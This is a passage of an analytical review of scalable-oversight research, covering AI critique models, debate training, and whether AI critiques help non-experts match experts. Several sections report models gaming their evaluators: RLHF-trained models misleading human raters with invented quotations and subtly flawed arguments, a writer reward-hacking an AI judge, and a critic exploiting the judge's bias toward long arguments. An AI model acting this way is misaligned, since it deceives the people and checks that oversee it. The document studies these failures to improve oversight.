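McAleese and colleagues' recheck of ChatGPT answers rated "flawless" was closer to ordinary practice. Contractors marked down 24% of the answers that the critic had flagged, compared with 6% when answers were rated a second time without critiques, but the critic had selected the answers in the first group.

This selection alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second contractor would mark down 60 of them unaided. If the critic flags 250 answers, including those 60, contractors who ignored the critiques would still mark down 24% of the flagged answers. If the critic flags 500, they would mark down at most 12%, and the critiques must have caused the rest of the 24%. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers the critic flagged, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from selection.

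Giving the same flagged answers to two groups of contractors, and showing the critiques to only one group, would isolate the effect of the critiques. If the group without critiques marked down 14% of the answers and the other group marked down 24%, the critiques would account for the difference of 10 percentage points.

Some of those 10 points could still come from persuasion rather than real errors. To check, researchers could ask experts who have not seen the critiques to examine the disputed answers without a time limit. They could also attach convincing but false critiques to answers known to be sound. If contractors marked down 8% more of these answers than they did without a critique, persuasion would be a serious problem. If they marked down almost no more, most of the 10 points would probably reflect real errors.

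McAleese and colleagues also found that when the reward model gave a critique a high score, contractors were more likely to confirm a problem and less likely to find a hallucinated one. The scores would therefore help a company decide which answers to recheck first. This correlation is weaker evidence that the problems were real, because the reward model had learned its preferences from the same pool of contractors.

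### Answers that become more convincing

Evaluators need the most help with answers that mislead them. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF sharply increased how often evaluators accepted wrong answers. The rate was highest, at 70.2% (up from 46.7%), for questions about long passages when training used a general reward model based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots.

The effect on all verdicts, whether the answer was right or wrong, was also large:

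| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better to reverse every verdict. They had reason to take care, since a correct verdict on a question earned them $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the training, depending on the task and reward, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

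Wen and colleagues did not test a critic, but their examples suggest where one could help. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, citing invented quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to national economies. An evaluator agreed because of the statistics. A critic could have pointed out that benefits to a country's economy aren't evidence about publishers' income, and the evaluator could have seen this without checking the figures.

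For the programs, the critic would have had to supply an input that made the program fail, which the evaluators' own tests often did not include. The evaluators could run the code, so one such input would have settled the verdict.

Other errors would be harder to expose. Some of the trained model's arguments were consistent throughout and contained only a subtle mistake about cause and effect. An evaluator with three minutes might not be able to tell whether the argument or the critique was right.

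Wen and colleagues tried one alternative, a probe of the model's internal activity. Such probes had recognized flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF. This seems a good reason to test critics on errors that arise naturally in training, as Wen and colleagues recommend, and not just on planted errors.

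### Training a critic against the writer

A critic can also take part in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI model instead of a person as the judge. One model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve math problems and to criticize solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided whether each solution was correct, and neither model had access to the correct answers during training.

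Without a critic, the writer soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, much as in the experiments with people. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The writer's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when a program checked the final answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the possible gain. The gain is only two points, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters more in practice because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

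The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the writer, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic can't earn anything under this rule by admitting that a solution is right, so it has an incentive to cause false rejections. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and longer. The judge was biased towards long arguments, so the critic won on almost all problems, which means the judge rejected nearly every sound solution.

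Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a set limit of 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless a rule like this restrains it. The drawback is that some flaws take more than 150 words to explain. They also tried using known answers to reward the critic, which worked but was slow.

The experiment shows that a critic can counteract training that exploits a judge, at least in mathematics and with an AI judge. People might be less swayed by length alone, or more vulnerable to other tactics.

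### A critic that is free to agree

A critic that only objects makes false rejections more likely, so one remedy is to let it approve an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used competition programming, which is close to the task on which critics had failed in 2024, and a set of visual logic puzzles. One model wrote an answer, a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then gave the verdict.

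They compared this with a setup in which the writer argued for its own answer and nobody replied. In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and left false rejection roughly unchanged. When the critic erred, it usually approved a wrong answer and seldom invented an objection, which helps explain why false rejection barely changed. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

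In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, so that advantage alone was evidently not enough. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and in these two pairs it wasn't. The judges in these pairs also mostly stopped checking answers themselves. In a sample of correct verdicts reviewed by Elasky and colleagues, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, mostly summarizing what the critic had said instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

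There is less evidence about people. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged answers by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. The model was right 46.1% of the time. People who criticized its answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and people who criticized the model's critiques reached 56.3%. These two percentages match 68 and 72 correct judgments out of 128, so the difference between them may be only four judgments. The result is still some evidence that judging a critique can be as easy as judging the answer.

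### When the wrong side argues well

To reach the right verdict with a critique model's help, people must be able to resist a convincing argument for the wrong one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the AI.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much rhetoric alone can sway people. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then made one side's arguments more manipulative by repeating an early claim, padding the argument, using jargon or adding logical fallacies. The manipulative side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Each of the 369 participants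 read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

The manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 60% of people would normally identify the culprit, manipulation by the other side would lower that to roughly 51%. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself, so it is unclear which caused the shift.

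Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so randomly chosen jargon would probably have less effect. But this choice is fairly realistic, because training also selects for whatever works on the judge. The participants had not read the stories and depended on the debaters for the facts, whereas an evaluator with the code or the source text can check more. The study reused the opponent's speeches from the original debate, so the opponent never responded to the manipulated arguments, though a critic usually has no opponent.

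Showing people an opposing argument can also keep them from benefiting when the AI is right. One group in *Human-AI Complementarity* saw two complete AI analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Unlike people who saw a single analysis with its verdict, they did not become less accurate when the AI's own verdict was wrong. But their accuracy did not improve when it was right. They may have ignored both arguments.

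### Errors that experts have marked

A fair test of whether people reach the right verdict needs both sound answers and answers with known flaws. The 2022 planted-flaw test had no sound summaries, and the 2024 test with pairs of programs could not show whether contractors who chose correctly did so for the right reason.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a better test. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the location or nature of the error. The science set, for example, has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to graduate-level questions.

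If a test set contains both sound solutions and flawed ones whose errors experts have marked, researchers can score an evaluator's verdict and reason separately. Suppose an evaluator rejects a flawed proof because a critique wrongly objects to its third step, when the real error is in the seventh. The verdict is right only by luck, and the same false objection would have led the evaluator to reject a sound proof. Researchers can detect this by comparing the evaluator's reason with the experts' marks, and they can use the sound solutions to measure how often false objections persuade evaluators.

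Recchia and colleagues have so far used the datasets to test models and have not given critiques to people. Models that were about equally good at reaching the right verdict sometimes differed considerably in how well they identified the error. On the science questions, for example, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini on verdicts but was worse at identifying the error. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

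The medical questions give an idea of how much help people might need. A single clinician correctly described the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best model did so in 80%. The flaws are natural, since the models had originally failed these questions. However, a panel of clinicians might have done better than one, and a language model judged whether each description matched the experts' notes.

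One part of the programming set is especially relevant to critics because its arguments, like lucky critiques, reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. The best model found the fault in 40% of these arguments and a human expert in 26%. Experts often disagreed about them, so some of the misses may be matters of opinion. Even so, a skilled programmer who reads a critique with the right verdict will often not notice that its reasons are wrong.

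## Whether critiques bring non-experts to expert level

If skilled programmers often overlook a wrong reason, people with less skill presumably overlook more of them. Critiques might still make up for some missing expertise, but that could mean several different things:

- Non-experts with a critic do as well as experts without one.
- A critic narrows the gap between non-experts and experts, which is called levelling here.
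- Non-experts with a critic do as well as experts with one.

The alternative to levelling is amplification, where a critic helps experts at least as much as non-experts and the gap stays or widens.

Suppose non-experts find 30% of flaws alone and 60% with a critic, while experts find 60% alone. With the critic, non-experts match unassisted experts. But experts can use the critic too, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 30 points to 10 if experts then find 70% of flaws, or grows to 35 if they find 95%.

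A proper test of whether critiques bring non-experts to expert level needs experts and non-experts, each working with and without critiques. Neither OpenAI study had this design, because Saunders and colleagues (2022) used a single pool of labelers and McAleese and colleagues (2024) used a single pool of contractors.

### Repairing programs with and without help

The closest test is in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 30 programmers, mostly college students, spent a total of 177 hours repairing incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. The 11 experts could solve problems that the practice site LeetCode rates as hard, and six had won medals in national or international programming olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

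The help came from a system that rewrote each program as smaller functions and described each one's subtask, rather than from a critique. In one rewritten program, people who saw the functions `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles` side by side quickly noticed that a third special case was missing. The system included a critic, but it commented on how to split the program up better, and its comments went to another model.

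Wen and colleagues scored a rewrite by how well people did when they repaired it:

$$\eta = \int_0^T a(t)\,dt$$

Here $a(t)$ is the share of tests that the program passes after $t$ minutes of repair. Suppose people have 60 minutes and a program passes 40% of its tests until someone fixes it completely. A fix after 20 minutes gives 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48, and a fix after 50 minutes gives 30.

People could not predict these scores better than chance. When they compared two rewrites without repairing either, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples. This raises a small concern about critics like CriticGPT, which learned from contractors' opinions of critiques rather than from how well people did when they used them.

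The results with and without help were as follows. The percentages match whole numbers of programs out of 30.

| | Repaired unassisted | Repaired assisted | Gain | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% (17) | 90.0% (27) | 33.3 points | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Non-experts | 30.0% (9) | 63.3% (19) | 33.3 points | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Gap | 26.7 points | 26.7 points | | | |

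Assisted non-experts repaired two more programs than unassisted experts. A lead that small could easily be luck, but the non-experts at least came close to the experts' unassisted level. Assistance added exactly ten programs to each group's total, so the non-experts were still far behind assisted experts, who repaired eight more.

Whether critiques narrowed the gap between non-experts and experts depends on the measure. The non-experts' success rate more than doubled, which was impossible for the experts because theirs started at 56.7%. The odds of repair (programs repaired divided by programs left broken) rose more for experts, from 17/13 to 27/3, than for non-experts, from 9/21 to 19/11. Each group repaired ten more programs with critiques, so a company that just wants more repaired programs would gain equally from helping either. If broken programs do serious harm, the experts' result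 is more impressive, since they left only 3 broken instead of 13, while assisted non-experts still left 11.

The experiment is also too small to show whether help narrows the gap between non-experts and experts. If we treat all the repairs as independent, the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from about 32 points narrower to 32 points wider. The times suggest some narrowing, as non-experts worked 3.3 times as fast with help and experts 2.4 times. Non-experts' programs passed 68% of the tests on average after 12 minutes with help, instead of 40 minutes without it.

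Wen and colleagues note that their non-experts were better than novice programmers, and that their study did not test programs with the subtle errors people tend to overlook. The results are also harder to apply to critics. The system checked that a rewritten program still gave the same outputs as the original, and the programmers knew that their job was to debug it. Unlike someone reading a critique, they did not have to decide whether to believe an accusation.

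### What the critic supplies and what the reader needs

A critique may bring a non-expert closer to expert level by supplying knowledge they lack. McAleese and colleagues noticed that some contractors didn't know a library that the code relied on. Similarly, a programmer who didn't know about the problem with `[[]] * n` would have no reason to check for it, but could easily confirm it once a comment described it. An expert who already knew about the problem would gain nothing from the comment.

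Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw alone with probability $u$. The critic describes the flaw with probability $c$, and an evaluator who had missed it recognizes the description as correct with probability $t$. If these are independent, an assisted evaluator finds the flaw with probability

$$u + (1-u)\,c\,t$$

The second term is the gain from the critic. Non-experts have more flaws left to find, so they gain more than experts if both groups recognize true comments equally often. In that case, the gap shrinks to $1 - ct$ of its original size.

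The case for amplification is that recognizing a true comment often takes the same knowledge as finding the flaw. If experts find 60% of flaws alone and non-experts 30%, the gap widens when

$$\frac{t_{\text{expert}}}{t_{\text{non-expert}}} > \frac{1-0.3}{1-0.6} = 1.75$$

If experts recognize 90% of true comments, for instance, non-experts would have to recognize fewer than about 51%. That seems unlikely for comments anyone can test by running the code, but quite possible for comments on an unfamiliar encryption library.

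Rejecting false comments also takes knowledge, so a critic can leave most of the gap between non-experts and experts in place even when both recognize true comments equally well. Suppose half of 100 answers are flawed. The critic describes 80% of the flaws and makes a false complaint about 40% of the sound answers. Everyone recognizes 90% of the true comments, but non-experts also believe 50% of the false ones, while experts believe 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody working without the critic rejects a sound answer.

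| | Non-experts | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, unassisted | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Flaws found, assisted | 80% | 89% | 8 points |
| Correct verdicts, unassisted | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Correct verdicts, assisted | 80% | 92% | 12 points |

A study that counted the flaws people found would show that critiques bring non-experts much closer to experts. When measured by correct verdicts, non-experts with critiques match experts without them, but critiques also help experts, so the gap between the two groups narrows by only about a fifth.

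Some evidence suggests that people can check a critique more easily than they can do the original task. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, people took 22.4 minutes to answer questions from a Chinese exam for students of English, and 15.5 minutes to judge a model's critiques. People can also endorse explanations of errors they might well have missed. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for errors in the text of 300 reports. They found and correctly classified between 45% and 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for the open model Qwen3. The same radiologists gave the model's explanations of errors an average rating of 4.57 out of 5.

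High ratings show that people accept good explanations, but not that they would reject bad ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites research on disinformation in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. The paper's best evidence that AI help narrows the gap between non-experts and experts comes from its own fact-checkers, who stopped benefiting from the AI's evidence once practice had made them more accurate.

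### Non-experts with a chat model in 2022

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, was an early attempt to find out how much non-experts can achieve with help. It used a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts judge the outcome at the end.

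Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no experts had to take part. Some questions came from exams at high-school to professional level. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question so that they couldn't read the whole story. They could ask the model anything in a chat window.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
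|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On these figures, the model's help closed 55% of the gap to expert level on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. But the expert level for exams was a guess about what a committee of experts could achieve, and the one for stories came from people without a time limit. Nobody measured how well experts did with the model's help.

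The results also cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each but left out the best performer. Without help, one of the two excluded participants scored 84% on the exam questions, and the other scored 89% on the stories. Excluding them was sensible because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. But they were the closest the study had to experts, so leaving them out removed its only clue to how the model affects people who are already good at the task.

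It is also doubtful how much the others learned to judge the model's claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that assisted participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the longer ones did harm. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants succeeded partly by following the simple rule of giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

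A rough calculation shows how far this rule could go. Suppose people know the answer to a share $k$ of the exam questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their unassisted accuracy then implies

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572, \quad \text{so } k \approx 0.43$$

If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, their accuracy becomes

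$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

The measured figure was 75.4%, but the close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions people found hard. Still, a team can do much better than either member alone without anyone evaluating an argument. This kind of gain disappears once a model knows everything its users know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with non-experts. In one, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments made people more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In the other, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, and some also received its advice on how to check the answers. The advice did not help overall. Both groups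 became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Bowman and colleagues saw the same weakness. Some of their participants accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they didn't know the subject and could do little to check. Even when the four participants' combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. This supports amplification, since an expert would presumably have recognized some of those claims as false. Today's best models are far ahead of all of these and make fewer false claims, but an evaluator who can't recognize a false claim still depends entirely on the model not to make one.

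### Experts and non-experts with the same advice

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested both experts and non-experts with and without the same written critiques of an answer. The closest trials gave both groups other kinds of AI advice.

In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2026), two experienced radiologists and three trainees diagnosed 127 brain tumours from scans. Each listed up to three possible diagnoses per case, then saw a similar list from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could revise their own.

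| Correct diagnosis | Trainees, before and after | Radiologists, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 48.0% → 58.8% | 69.3% → 71.3% | 21.3 → 12.5 points |
| Anywhere on the list | 62.5% → 81.1% | 80.7% → 90.2% | 18.2 → 9.1 points |

With the AI's help, the gap between trainees and radiologists narrowed in both percentage points and odds. The trainees' lists of possible diagnoses became as good as the radiologists' had been without help, but their first choices were still about ten points behind. The AI could suggest a diagnosis that a trainee had not considered, but the trainee still had to decide whether it was more likely than the others. An evaluator who reads a critique has much the same problem, because the critique adds possible flaws but the evaluator must still reach a verdict.

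With the AI's help, the radiologists produced better final lists than the AI did alone. The AI's own lists contained the right diagnosis in 85.0% of cases. The trainees' final lists were slightly worse than the AI's, so on this measure they would have done better if they had used the AI's lists unchanged.

With only five readers, one unusually good or bad trainee could change the result considerably. Every reader looked at each case twice, and no group took the second look without help. The AI also received a written report on each scan from a radiologist with ten years' experience, and the readers never saw these reports. Some of the trainees' improvement may therefore have come from that radiologist's observations, passed on through the AI.

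*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to judging an answer. In the trial, 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific and directed at effort. Everyone first studied the guidelines. They then saw GPT-4's verdict on each response, sometimes with reasons or highlighted words. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

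AI advice made people somewhat more accurate overall, and the benefit did not differ significantly between tutors and the public. But the study can't show whether advice narrows or widens the gap between experts and non-experts, because the two groups were about equally accurate without help (69.6% for tutors and 71.4% for the public). Tutoring experience evidently gave people little advantage once everyone had read the guidelines.

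The two groups did use the advice differently. When GPT-4 was wrong and gave both reasons and highlights, the public made the same mistake 84% of the time and the tutors 72%. Combined with their overall accuracy, these figures imply the following:

| With reasons and highlights | Public | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 92% | 84% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 16% | 28% |
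| Right overall | 76.8% | 72.9% |

The public did better because they followed advice that was usually correct. If each group's habits stayed the same, the tutors would do better than the public once the AI's accuracy fell below about 60%. A test with a fairly reliable critic can therefore make deference look like skill, and its results may not hold for harder answers, where the critic makes more mistakes.

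Experts and novices show similar differences in ordinary work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often directed the AI step by step and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often copied its output or delegated the task, and reviewed the results superficially. However, people who worked more carefully, in ways that preserved their own understanding, tended to complete less of the task.

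Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Experts are more likely than non-experts to know something the AI doesn't, so they have a better chance of improving on its work. A critic that is better than both groups could still bring non-experts level with experts, but mainly because everyone would do best to follow it. Both groups' accuracy would then depend on the critic's, and they would tend to miss the errors it misses.

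### AI comments on experts' reviews

Experts can also find AI comments useful. The largest experiment took place at ICLR 2025, an AI research conference where specialists review one another's papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for feedback from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers received the feedback an hour after submitting their review, and only they and the conference organizers could see it.

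Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. The comparison is slightly uneven because the system withheld feedback when a review was already well written or when the system's comments failed a quality check. But even if reviewers had updated none of the reviews from which feedback was withheld, the rate for all reviews selected for feedback would have been 22.4%, still more than twice that of the control group.

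The system made 69,836 comments, and reviewers acted on about 12,200 of them (17.5%), as counted by a language model. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the updated review in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their feedback, so the figure doesn't describe the typical review.

In one example, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system generated a comment that the paper already included results for Llama 2, with a question about what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The comment showed the reviewer what they had missed, but they needed to know the field to write a better question.

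The trial is weaker evidence about critiques of answers than its size suggests. The system commented on the review, not the paper, and Thakkar and colleagues designed it not to suggest new criticisms. Most of its comments asked reviewers to make vague remarks more specific. It seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of them and quote the paper as proof. Reviews became clearer, but reviewers' scores did not change significantly on average, and neither did the acceptance rate (32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 30.8% for the others). The trial also had no non-experts for comparison. It shows that experts will use AI comments on their own work, which is necessary for amplification but doesn't establish it.

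Experts are not especially reliable at rejecting wrong AI judgments either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The argument for amplification assumes that experts can filter out false comments, but here they missed more than half. The study had no group of non-experts, so we can't tell whether expertise helped.

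### Where experts still do the work

A non-expert who uses a critic may also be relying on experts who helped train it. Contractors produced training data for CriticGPT by inserting bugs into code, describing them and ranking critiques. Inserting a subtle bug requires understanding the program well enough to break it without making the fault obvious, so contractors without that understanding can't easily do it.

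Medical studies show the same dependence on experts, even when the AI finds more errors than most of the people in the test. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts planted errors in radiology reports, such as writing "left" for "right" or leaving a finding out of the conclusion. After seeing a few examples, DeepSeek-R1 found 84.4% of the errors in the main test. Two residents found 51.6% and 53.1%, and more senior radiologists found 68.8% to 93.8%.

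The researchers then ran the model on 800 real reports. It correctly identified 117 errors, but only 56.5% of its alarms were true, which implies about 90 false ones. Two senior radiologists judged which alarms were true. The residents' scores suggest that a beginner could learn a good deal from the true alarms, but Shen and colleagues didn't test whether residents could tell them from the false ones.

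Wang and colleagues relied on experts even more heavily. Two radiologists with 18 and 21 years' experience read more than 140,000 reports from two hospitals and labeled the errors. Qwen3 far outperformed the three less experienced radiologists when judged against these labels. But if both senior radiologists missed an error, a model's correct report of it would count as a false alarm. The experts' knowledge therefore limits both what such a test can measure and what can be learned from it.

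*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, raised a significant issue and had enough evidence behind it. The study used this laborious method because two AI reviewers can look equally good overall when one exaggerates minor concerns and the other misses flaws in method that any specialist would notice. A non-expert who read both reviews would have little basis for choosing between them.

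General skill may not be enough in code review, since even the very experienced engineers Trębacz described struggled to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred AI-led reviews, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

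Familiarity with the code complicates any comparison between experts and non-experts. A junior developer who wrote a function may know at once that a comment misreads its purpose, while a senior engineer from another team has to investigate. If the comment is about a subtle security flaw, the senior engineer could easily have the advantage. A trial that sorted people only by years of experience would mix these cases together, so trials should also record how well each person knows the code and test them with both true and false comments.
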